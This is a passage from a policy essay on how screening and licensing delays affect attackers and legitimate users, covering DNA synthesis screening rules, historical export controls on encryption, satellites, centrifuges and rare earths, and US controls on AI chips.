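| Hurdle | Cost to the laboratory | Cost to the attacker | Who continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of belonging to a research institution | $50 | $30,000 | Only the laboratory |
| Two-month wait | $6,000 | $1,000 | Only the attacker |

A laboratory can easily prove its identity because it already has an address, a publication record and a safety office, all of which an attacker lacks. But a two-month wait hurts the laboratory more, because it must keep paying its staff, while an attacker with no deadline loses little.

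Studies of welfare programmes have found that application hurdles can improve or worsen targeting. In an Indonesian experiment, Vivi Alatas and colleagues (2016) compared villages where households had to apply for a cash benefit with villages where officials considered them automatically. Recipients were much poorer in the villages that required applications, mainly because better-off families expected to fail the asset test and didn't apply. Making the application slightly harder did not improve targeting further. In the United States, Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li (2019) studied the closure of offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10 percent, but the number of recipients fell by 16 percent, so the closures disproportionately discouraged people who would have qualified.

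The Indonesian hurdle worked largely because applicants expected a real test after it. DNA screening is meant to create the same expectation among attackers.

### How a provider screens an order

A customer who needs synthetic DNA sends a company the sequence, and the company manufactures the DNA and ships it. Researchers use it to develop medicines, vaccines and crops, but someone could also use it to make a dangerous virus.

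The company first runs software that compares the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. It then checks the customer. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes US health department guidance that asks providers to verify the customer's identity, consult government lists of blocked people and firms, and look for warning signs, such as no clear need for the DNA. If something looks wrong, a scientifically trained employee reviews the order and may ask for documents. The company then ships the DNA, refuses the order or reports it to the authorities.

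An industry protocol sets a stricter rule for genes from regulated pathogens. According to *Next steps for access to safe, secure DNA synthesis*, companies that follow it supply those genes only to genuine government laboratories, universities, non-profit institutes and industrial laboratories doing legitimate research.

Checking the sequence is cheap, and several tools are free, but checking the customer costs more. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders only once, the human check would add 7 to 20 percent to the cost and the AI-assisted check less than 2 percent.

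Figures on delay and false alarms are scarcer, because providers rarely publish how many honest orders they flag or how long they hold them. For *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) interviewed DNA providers and the scientists who buy from them. Nearly all said that the biggest burden of screening was not knowing what counted as good enough. Scientists could not predict which sequences a company would flag or which documents would satisfy it, and finding out delayed their work. Hovde and colleagues, who favour mandatory screening, don't estimate the length of these delays.

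Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many honest customers, because attackers are so rare. Suppose providers receive a million orders a year, 10 of them from attackers. If screening flags nine of those 10 and 1 percent of the honest orders, staff must review about 10,000 honest orders to find the nine from attackers. If each review took three days, honest customers would wait a combined 30,000 days. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would reduce that wait by nine-tenths without letting another attacker through.

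Many of the flagged customers would be vaccine developers and others who study dangerous pathogens for good reasons, so screening can slow some of the people who build defences. Hovde and colleagues suggest giving screening companies the federal list of institutions registered to handle such pathogens, so that researchers at those institutions could skip repeated checks. IFP proposes a credential that a researcher would earn once and use with every DNA provider and with AI companies that check users' identities.

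### From voluntary checks to a federal policy

Companies began screening before any government asked them to. *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025) recounts how the Guardian newspaper bought a piece of smallpox DNA in 2006. Three years later, five of the largest DNA synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on good practice. In 2010, the US government issued voluntary guidance that recommended screening sequences and customers, alerting the FBI to suspicious orders and keeping records for at least eight years.

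In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that would require researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy DNA from suppliers that screened (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). But researchers could comply by finding a supplier's self-attestation on its website, according to guidance in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025). The purchasing rule was due to start on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

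The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its main requirements. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.) Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved "Adherent Suppliers".

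To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with an approved system. It must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that an approved system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screening systems and suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for it for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution,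 so universities have a strong reason to supervise purchases.

The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, ending on October 11, 2027. A Chinese news report by Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"), relays reactions that the journal Science collected from biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thought the policy would make misuse harder but would create a great deal of extra work for universities' biosafety officers.

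Critics also identified several gaps:

- Private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding can still buy from suppliers that don't screen.
- Orders shorter than 50 nucleotides fall outside the requirement.
- Benchtop machines already in use are exempt. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but doesn't oblige them to.
- The policy applies only in the United States, and it doesn't address ways of altering pathogens that need no synthetic DNA.
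- A future president could revise or withdraw it.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who raised some of these points, considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Such spending would help against natural outbreaks too.

### Proposed laws in the United States and abroad

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would close the largest of these gaps by covering every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to buyers in the United States, whoever funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. Inspectors would audit providers and test them at random intervals. Courts could fine companies that broke the rules up to $750,000 and individuals up to $500,000.

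The bill also limits the burden on honest customers. Providers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a record of legitimate work, and customers could skip identity checks for clearly harmless products.

Neither chamber had passed a screening bill when NTI reviewed the legislation on November 12, 2026. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on August 31, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Bills that have not become law lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

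Major American DNA synthesis companies support a screening law that covers the whole domestic market. A company that screens voluntarily pays for checks that its competitors can skip, and a universal rule would remove that disadvantage. Chip exporters, by contrast, complain about American export licensing because it does not bind their Japanese or Chinese competitors.

Other governments have moved towards mandatory screening. IFP reported in June 2026 that the EU's Biotech Act included screening provisions, that the UK had named mandatory screening a priority, and that New Zealand had introduced legislation. None of these mandates was yet in force. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* describes screening across the European Economic Area as largely voluntary and uneven.

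In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, estimated that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, or a net benefit of £150 million a year. These figures imply annual costs of about £60 million. The benefit depends heavily on how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent one, and nobody can measure either well. A minister said in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), that the science department had invited the think tank to present the study.

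American rules may already affect some foreign companies. The IFP essay cites a conversation with a German provider that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Chinese providers have had less contact with the American system. They make up about a third of the world's gene-length DNA providers, but Hovde and colleagues found only one that had attested to following the 2024 framework.

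### How much screening has to be in place

No known attacker has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so nobody can count how many attackers screening has stopped. Researchers instead test providers with orders that should arouse suspicion. Esvelt's group reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 providers had shipped the test material. Experts disputed the method used in published testing, but IFP says several unpublished studies also found screening inadequate. The IFP writers worked on one of those studies, and outsiders can't check the results. If the findings are roughly right, screening has burdened honest customers with checks that would have stopped few determined attackers.

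Experts cited by Hovde and colleagues estimate that about 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. IFP wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen by 2030. Most orders are already screened, but the world has not reached that target because large companies handle a disproportionate share of orders and many small ones may not screen. An attacker could order from those small companies.

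IFP and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modelled what happens as more providers screen. In their model, an attacker may give up before ordering, find a provider that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or fail and try again. They found almost no benefit from raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent, but rapid gains once it passed 50 to 60 percent.

A simpler calculation shows why the response to a refused order matters. Let *b* be the chance that a provider blocks an order, and *r* the chance that a blocked attacker gives up or gets caught before trying again. If attackers choose providers at random and otherwise keep trying, their chance of eventually succeeding is (1 − *b*)/(1 − *b*(1 − *r*)). The results below assume screening providers catch 90 percent of dangerous orders.

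| Share of providers that screen | Success if no blocked attacker stops | Success if half stop after each refusal | Success if nine in ten stop after each refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 100 percent | 90 percent | 84 percent |
| 50 percent | 100 percent | 71 percent | 58 percent |
| 80 percent | 100 percent | 44 percent | 30 percent |

If customers face no consequences after a refused order, screening only delays a persistent attacker. Reporting suspicious orders to the police can turn that delay into a lasting obstacle. Much of the new federal policy's potential value therefore comes from its reporting and record-keeping rules, provided that someone investigates the reports.

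IFP also relies on deterrence. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars were equipped. IFP therefore wants attackers to remain unsure which DNA providers screen, and warns against publishing a list of those that do. The November policy includes such a list because federally funded researchers need to know which providers they may buy from. A law covering every provider would largely resolve this conflict, since attackers would have to assume that any of them might screen.

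Uncertainty about what documents a company will accept mostly burdens honest scientists, and a government can reduce it by publishing clear requirements for customers. The government can still keep its tests of providers secret, because uncertainty about which companies screen deters attackers.

Screening may also become less effective as technology improves. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), Sentinel Bio's staff wrote that new methods of assembling DNA meant gene-length screening was not enough by itself, and that many screening systems might need updates because AI agents had become more capable. They are optimistic about fixing these problems but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

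### Low friction and friction for its own sake

The IFP essay has the same broad aim as Toner's adaptation buffer. It proposes delaying attackers while governments and companies develop vaccines, treatments and protective equipment. The Senate bill likewise calls screening a "stopgap" until the government has a fuller biosecurity strategy. Yet one of IFP's targets for 2030 is that legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and with little friction. IFP hopes to gain time by refusing, deterring and catching attackers while changing little for everyone else.

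A government that wanted friction for its own sake might impose a six-week wait on every DNA order. This would delay even an attacker whom screening missed. But vaccine researchers often design a piece of DNA, test it and order an improved version. A team that went through five rounds would lose 30 weeks, while an attacker who needed one delivery would lose six. By Nichols and Zeckhauser's standard, the wait is a poor ordeal because it burdens the defenders more than the person it is supposed to stop.

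DNA providers can screen customers without long waits partly because the sequence ordered is evidence of its purpose. An order for 1,000 AI chips looks the same whether the buyer wants to forecast the weather or train a model for cyberattacks, so officials have to rely more on who the buyer is and on inspections after delivery. They may need slower and more intrusive checks to match the accuracy of DNA screening, or may end up screening chip buyers less accurately.

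### What security rules did to pathogen research

Laws on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens provide evidence of how tighter controls affect legitimate research over several years. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to US senators and news organisations, and five people died. Congress responded with the USA PATRIOT Act, which barred certain groups of people from possessing "select agents", pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous. A 2002 law required laboratories to register and people with access to pass a government background check.

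In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman (2010) looked for the laws' effects by comparing scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the select agent list.

After 2002, more scientists published on both listed pathogens, more newcomers entered the field, and more organisations worked together. Dias and co-authors had expected a few registered institutions to become gatekeepers, but this didn't happen. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but fewer with them on anthrax research that didn't need live, virulent bacteria. That decline did little for security, because the work didn't involve the most dangerous material.

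The study also found two clear drawbacks. Author turnover rose, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research, and each paper took roughly two to five times as much research funding as before.

Growth in the number of papers doesn't show that the rules were harmless, because the government greatly increased biodefence funding at the same time. Without the rules, the same money might have produced far more research. But the rise in cost per paper may exaggerate the rules' effect. Some of the new money paid for secure laboratories and for developing vaccines and drugs, which can take years and may produce few papers. Newcomers to a field also need time to become productive. The study gives good evidence that research became less efficient after 2002, but it doesn't show how much of the loss came from paperwork and background checks.

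Counts of papers also can't show whether the rules kept pathogens from anyone dangerous. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, sent the 2001 letters. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had lawful access to anthrax. Registering his laboratory would not have stopped him, though closer supervision of its staff might have.

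## Whether delayed buyers find other suppliers: earlier dual-use export controls

A DNA company that refuses an attacker's order achieves little if another company fills it. Export controls have the same weakness, because a delayed buyer may find a supplier in another country or learn to make the item at home. Exporters blame slow licences for lost customers, but their surveys seldom track what those customers did next. Four other controls provide better evidence: US limits on encryption software in the 1990s, US licensing of commercial satellites after 1999, international controls on uranium enrichment equipment, and China's licensing of rare earths since April 2025.

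### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Before 1996, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the United States treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions. In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of commercial encryption products to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export products with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted a plan to build in key recovery, a way for the authorities to unlock a message. Officials wanted police and intelligence agencies to be able to keep reading foreign communications.

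Keys this short gave little protection. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. A 40-bit key has 65,536 times fewer possibilities, so a machine of the same speed would find one in about three seconds. It would need about two billion times the age of the universe to find a 128-bit key.

The limit on key length mattered more than the time officials took to decide on a licence. A company could apply for a licence to sell a stronger product to a named bank, but it could not apply for one for each of the millions of people who might download a web browser. Netscape and Microsoft therefore gave foreign users versions with 40-bit keys.

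Foreign companies sold the stronger encryption products that export controls kept American companies from selling abroad. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used methods that allow longer keys than the 56-bit standard. The researchers judged foreign and American products to be similar in quality on average.

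Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, built its business around US limits on encryption exports. German banks could not get strong encryption in American browsers, so Brokat sold them software that raised a 40-bit browser to 128 bits during each session. By September 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market and enough American customers to justify a US office with 20 staff. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American firms had also lost sales of banking software that the rules were not meant to restrict. Some American companies, including RSA and Sun, responded by buying expertise abroad and keeping it there, where they could ship products under looser rules.

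The count of products shows that alternatives existed, but not how many people used them. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1996 government study that found American software still dominated world markets. The study also concluded that export controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software.

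The US government dropped most of its limits on encryption exports in January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, it still reviewed each product before sale, required reports after export, and required licenses for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

The controls failed to keep strong encryption from people who badly wanted it. PGP, a free program for encrypting email, had circulated outside the United States since 1991, and a foreign ministry, a drug cartel or a terrorist group could easily get it. But most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, and the controls kept strong encryption out of the default browser abroad from the mid-1990s until 2000. The controls therefore slowed adoption much more than proliferation, and they probably left a good deal of ordinary foreign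 traffic readable for several years.

The controls don't fully explain the delay in default encryption, however. Websites kept sending most pages unencrypted long after 2000, partly because the necessary certificates cost money. In October 2016, Mozilla recorded the first day on which more than half of the pages Firefox users loaded were encrypted.

The weakened software also outlasted the rules. Many servers and browsers kept the old export-strength options to stay compatible with old software. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker on the network could make a modern browser and website fall back on them. The flaw, called FREAK, initially affected over a third of the websites with certificates that browsers trusted. These sites would accept a 512-bit RSA key, which is short for RSA, and the researchers could break one in hours with about $100 of rented computing. The flaw exposed Americans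 as well as foreigners, 15 years after the government had dropped the restriction.

### Commercial satellites after 1999

Satellites are much harder to copy than software, and in the 1990s few companies outside the United States built them. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, traces the change in licensing to a failed Chinese launch in 1996 that destroyed an American-built satellite. US authorities accused two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, of helping Chinese engineers find the causes of this and an earlier failure, help that might also have improved Chinese missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's munitions list in March 1999, which put them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

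Under the Commerce rules, a company with an export licence could let foreign engineers work on the satellite and exchange information about it without asking again. Licensing under State's stricter rules was also slower. In Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), a government spokesperson said Commerce should be able to decide on a satellite licence in less than half the time State then took, unless the law also required notice to Congress.

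American manufacturers lost market share after the change, but estimates of how much vary widely. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) puts their share of the world market at 61 percent in 2000 and 41 percent in 2005. A study reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* put the share at 45 percent in 2000, down 30 percentage points in one year, and attributed most of the damage to export controls. The Space Review gives an average of 83 percent before 1999 and 50 percent afterwards.

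Part of the disagreement may come from timing. The Satellite Industry Association, which supplied the first set of figures, records revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. A count of new orders would show a rule's effect at once. The 1999 rules can't explain much of the association's 2000 figures, because customers had ordered those satellites earlier.

Hoffner doubts that licensing caused most of the decline. The collapse of technology shares and the 2001 recession hit American satellite businesses hard, and the operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. Europe and China also had their own reasons to build up their space industries, such as wanting navigation systems that didn't depend on the American GPS. The strongest evidence is that the American share recovered to 69 percent in 2013, when satellites were still under ITAR, as they had been when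 customers ordered the ones launched that year.

This recovery shows that strict licensing didn't permanently drive buyers away, but Hoffner accepts that the share might have been higher under looser rules. In a 2007 government study, companies reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing problems. That was about 17 percent of foreign sales but only 1 percent of the US space industry's revenue. In a follow-up study in 2014, about a fifth of respondents thought US rules had encouraged foreign firms to offer products free of American parts. Both studies relied on answers from companies that wanted looser rules.

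The best-known substitute was the "ITAR-free" satellite, which the French company Alcatel began marketing in 2002. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005, six years after the American rules changed. These satellites appealed mainly to customers who wanted to launch from China or sell there, which American rules made difficult or impossible. The Space Review reported that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to US export rules since the change, so customers who wanted access to China faced something closer to a ban than to a slow licence.

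By 2013 Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned its "ITAR-free" product line. State Department investigators had found that the line's most profitable model contained American parts, which suppliers such as Aeroflex in New York had exported without licences. European engineers had found it harder to replace every American component than the advertising suggested.

Smaller components were easier to replace. An industry executive told Via Satellite in 2008 that foreign companies would not have developed their own radios and star trackers, the sensors that orient a satellite, if the United States had been a more open supplier. Many of those companies presumably could still make these parts after 2014, when Congress let most commercial satellites return to Commerce Department licensing. That change still did not allow sales to China.

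It is probably impossible to say how much of the lost market share came from licensing, as Via Satellite (2000) conceded when the rules were new. The most defensible conclusion is that American firms lost the Chinese market because of strict licences, which also helped foreign component makers, but that the wider decline in market share had several causes and later reversed.

### Nuclear supply controls

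Controls on nuclear equipment show what happens when the buyer is a government prepared to spend decades on a project. Suppliers have usually refused suspect buyers outright instead of making them wait, so most of the delay is the time buyers take to evade the refusal.

Many of these controls concern gas centrifuges, which spin uranium at high speed to separate the form needed for a bomb. As early as 1954, US occupation authorities in West Germany blocked Brazil's attempt to buy centrifuges from a firm there, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. In 1992 the main supplier countries agreed to control dual-use items that could help make nuclear weapons. They tell one another when they refuse a licence, and they promise not to fill an order that another member has refused.

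The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) gives evidence that these refusals slowed some countries. The office, which advised the US Congress, reported that Pakistan abandoned its work on plutonium when foreign help ended. Pakistan relied heavily on theft, smuggling and the black market for uranium enrichment. The refusals probably also helped slow the Argentine and Brazilian programmes until both countries were ready to accept international nonproliferation rules.

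Even leaky controls make a programme harder to run. A government has to find an unscrupulous seller, who may not have enough of the item and may be unable to provide spare parts or technical help. The government may have to use a more expensive production method. Each illegal purchase also risks revealing the programme to other governments.

The office also suggested that, without controls, South Africa could have built dozens of nuclear weapons instead of six, and Iraq might have had one before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. These are conjectures, and the office itself considered the delay "probably impossible to quantify".

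Smugglers eventually became alternative suppliers. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how centrifuge technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. By 2003 Iran had been working on centrifuges for over 15 years, which suggests that black-market designs did not bring quick success.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, argues that controls no longer offer much protection. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) points out that the basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and that the skills and machine tools needed to make it have spread since. He believes nearly any country could now build one without foreign help or controlled materials, and cites formerly secret American and British government studies in support. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014),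 he examined 21 centrifuge programmes and found that 14 countries had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources.

Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that the technological barrier disappeared gradually during the 1970s and 1980s, but that running a research programme remained difficult. Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of weak institutions. He accepts that controls can make such weaknesses worse, and that they still help to restrict more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

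His evidence strongly suggests that export controls cannot permanently prevent a capable state from enriching uranium. It is weaker on how long they delayed each country, because he studied programmes that existed and could not count governments that never started one. Many of the states that built centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, chose not to build weapons, so a supplier's failure to block centrifuges did not always lead to a bomb.

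Kemp's findings fit the earlier evidence of delay if the obstacle shrank over time. *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023) likewise concludes that denying dual-use technology slowed determined governments but rarely stopped them, and encouraged some to develop their own. The delay was most useful where politics changed during it, as in Argentina and Brazil.

### China's rare-earth licences

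China controls the rare-earth market far more completely than the United States ever controlled encryption or satellites. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 elements used in products from electric cars to missiles. Zhou (2026), in a law-firm briefing, describes other sources as limited and often worse in cost and quality. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and certain magnets containing them. The rule applies to exports to every country.

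The Chinese supplier applies, but the foreign customer must provide technical documents and explain how it will use the material. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, told clients to expect a wait of up to 45 working days (nine weeks), or longer for sensitive or incomplete applications.

Many companies waited longer. In September 2025 firms told the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China that they had received only 19 of the 141 licences they had applied for, according to Table.Media's *Survey* (2025). Some of the other 122 applications may still have been pending, so this is not a refusal rate. Porylo's *China Export Controls Concerning* reports a later survey of about 130 companies, in which 40 percent said approval took longer than the official 45 days and 40 percent said it added more than two months to deliveries. By April 2026 the European Chamber had seen only slight improvement,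 and licences could still take several months. China's commerce ministry disputes this. Its spokesman said that officials approve compliant civilian applications promptly, according to Wang's *China approves compliant rare earth exports for civilian use* (2025).

A nine-week wait for magnets would force a carmaker that holds three weeks' supply to halt production for six weeks, even though the magnets are a small part of the car's cost. One company in the later survey estimated that the controls could cost it more than €250 million, according to Bloomberg's *Europeans Tally Huge Costs of China's Controls on Critical Goods* (2025).

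China's officials could also speed up approvals when they chose. The European Chamber's *Statement on China's Export Controls on Rare Earth Elements* (2025) reports that after about 40 European companies met the commerce ministry on May 27, 2025, approvals rose and the most urgent cases seemed to go first. Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the ministry said it was ready to keep helping with European licences and hoped that Europe would in return help resolve cases involving Chinese buyers of dual-use goods. That request is fairly direct evidence that China was using licences as a bargaining tool, whereas the faster approvals alone could mean that an overloaded office was trying to prevent the worst shortages.

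The EU chamber also concluded that the controls had helped force the United States to negotiate, according to The Star's *Brussels must resist 'passive' role in US-China trade war, EU chamber urges* (2026). China announced much broader controls in October 2025, then suspended them for a year after trade talks. On November 9, 2026, it extended the suspension by only two months, to January 10, 2027. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the licences introduced in April 2025 were never part of the suspension and remain in force.

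Foreign governments have responded by paying for other sources. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price. In October 2026 the European Commission chose 46 new projects to diversify supplies of critical raw materials (EUbusiness, *Brussels selects 46 new projects to bolster EU supply*, 2026). Later that month members of the European Parliament backed a new agency for joint purchasing and stockpiling (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push export controls, €2b centre to secure critical resources*, 2026).

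These are plans for future supply, and few of them help a factory that needs magnets now. About a third of the companies in the chamber's survey planned to move some sourcing away from China, and 43 percent were undecided. In April 2026 the chamber's president, Jens Eskelund, saw no sign that Europe was becoming less dependent on China. He doubted that anyone knew whether European factories could make even toothpaste without Chinese suppliers, according to The Star's *EU firms continue to rely on China despite restrictions, chamber says* (2026).

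Japan's experience suggests how long the change may take. After China cut rare-earth shipments in 2010, Japan helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company. Lynas first produced separated dysprosium, one of the elements whose export China now licenses, only in May 2025.

### What predicts substitution

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, how well export controls work depends on five factors: the sophistication of the weapon, the industrial development of the country that wants it, the availability of dual-use items, cooperation among suppliers, and enforcement. The first three largely determine how easily a buyer can copy the item or do without it.

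| Item | Other suppliers | What a substitute required | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Firms in 35 countries | Programmers and published methods | About four years for Brokat to win half its market |
| Satellites | A few, mostly in Europe | A redesign without American parts | Three years to the first advertised model, six to its launch |
| Centrifuges | A few states and smugglers | A long-running engineering programme | Over 15 years of work in Iran by 2003 |
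| Heavy rare earths | Almost none outside China | A mine and a refinery | About 15 years for Lynas to produce dysprosium |

These times are only a rough guide, because each buyer had a different goal and some started before the control. But the order makes sense, since a programmer can copy an encryption method from a published paper, while a refinery takes years of construction and practice.

A control lasts longer when there are few suppliers and they cooperate. An analysis described in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* likewise recommends focusing quantum controls on components that only a few companies in allied countries make. When Washington refused an encryption sale, the customer could turn to dozens of other willing sellers. Nuclear suppliers closed some of these gaps by telling each other which sales they had refused.

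The quantity a buyer needs also matters, because a few machines are easier to smuggle than a steady supply of parts. The Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) recounts how the Soviet Union paid about $17 million for nine machines that helped make its submarines much quieter. The US Defense Department estimated that compensating for the quieter submarines would cost $30 billion. Some of the improvement had begun before the machines arrived, but the case shows how little a buyer may have to spend to evade controls when it needs only a few machines. A carmaker needs new magnets every week, so one smuggled shipment wouldn't keep its factory running.

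A buyer's decision to switch suppliers also depends on how long it expects the rule to last. Switching saves money if its one-time cost is less than the total the buyer expects to lose to licence delays while the rule is in force. Suppose a company loses $1 million on each delayed order, places four orders a year and would pay $20 million to switch. It would save money by switching only if it expected the delays to last more than five years. A government that wants a temporary delay can therefore reduce switching by setting an end date that buyers believe.

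A buyer that has paid to switch may not return to its original supplier after the export control ends. If American satellite parts became easy to get tomorrow, a European firm that had designed its own star tracker would still have the design and the engineers.

Unpredictable waits for licences encourage buyers to look for other suppliers, but unpredictable rules can also discourage investment in those suppliers. A new refinery has to earn money for decades, and its customers might return to China if licences became easy to get. The guaranteed price for MP Materials reduces that risk. Without such support, an exporting country that repeatedly tightens and relaxes its controls might keep customers dependent for longer than one that announces a permanent ban.

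Buyers with more resources usually get around export controls sooner. Deutsche Bank could pay Brokat for stronger encryption, whereas a person with an ordinary browser would probably not have noticed that its encryption was weak. Money alone isn't always enough, because a buyer also has to be able to use what it buys. Libya could afford centrifuge equipment but lacked the organisation to use it well. A similar delay could therefore hold back a small terrorist group for much longer than a state, unless the group can copy what it needs.

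AI includes items at both ends of this range. Advanced chips are hard to make, although China is developing its own. Open-weight models can be copied by anyone with enough hardware. *Sovereign by necessity* recommends that countries without leading AI companies keep such models available in case they lose access to American ones. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. In a government test, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times. A user cut off from those closed models could switch to an open-weight model within days, but it would be weaker.

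## What licensing has done to the flow of AI chips

Advanced AI chips resemble rare earths more than encryption software, because few companies can make them and a large buyer needs tens of thousands. Since October 2022 the United States has used its lead in chip design to restrict their export. For most of that time it refused Chinese buyers outright, while Gulf buyers faced long waits, so what happened in China mainly shows the effect of denying licenses rather than delaying them.

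| Date | Change in US policy | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most advanced AI chips going to China | Refusal |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits, and licences for over 40 more countries | Refusal for China, delay elsewhere |
| October 2024 | A single approval for trusted data centres | Less delay after an initial check |
| January 2025 | The diffusion framework, with caps for most countries | Little, because BIS never enforced it |
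| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20 chip going to China | Refusal until July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of the faster H200 | Delay, disclosure and a quantity limit |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese firms, and for five more countries | Too recent to measure |

### The first China rules and the Gulf delays

BIS announced the first controls on October 7, 2022. Officials reviewed applications to sell the most advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning they would refuse unless the applicant showed a strong reason to approve. The law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this policy as effectively barring the exports.

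The export limit depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that connection on its A100 and offered the slower version to Chinese customers as the A800 within about a month. It later did the same with the faster H100. Chinese firms could buy both versions without a licence until October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits. In that first year, the refusal of licences left Chinese buyers with some loss of performance but delayed few of them.

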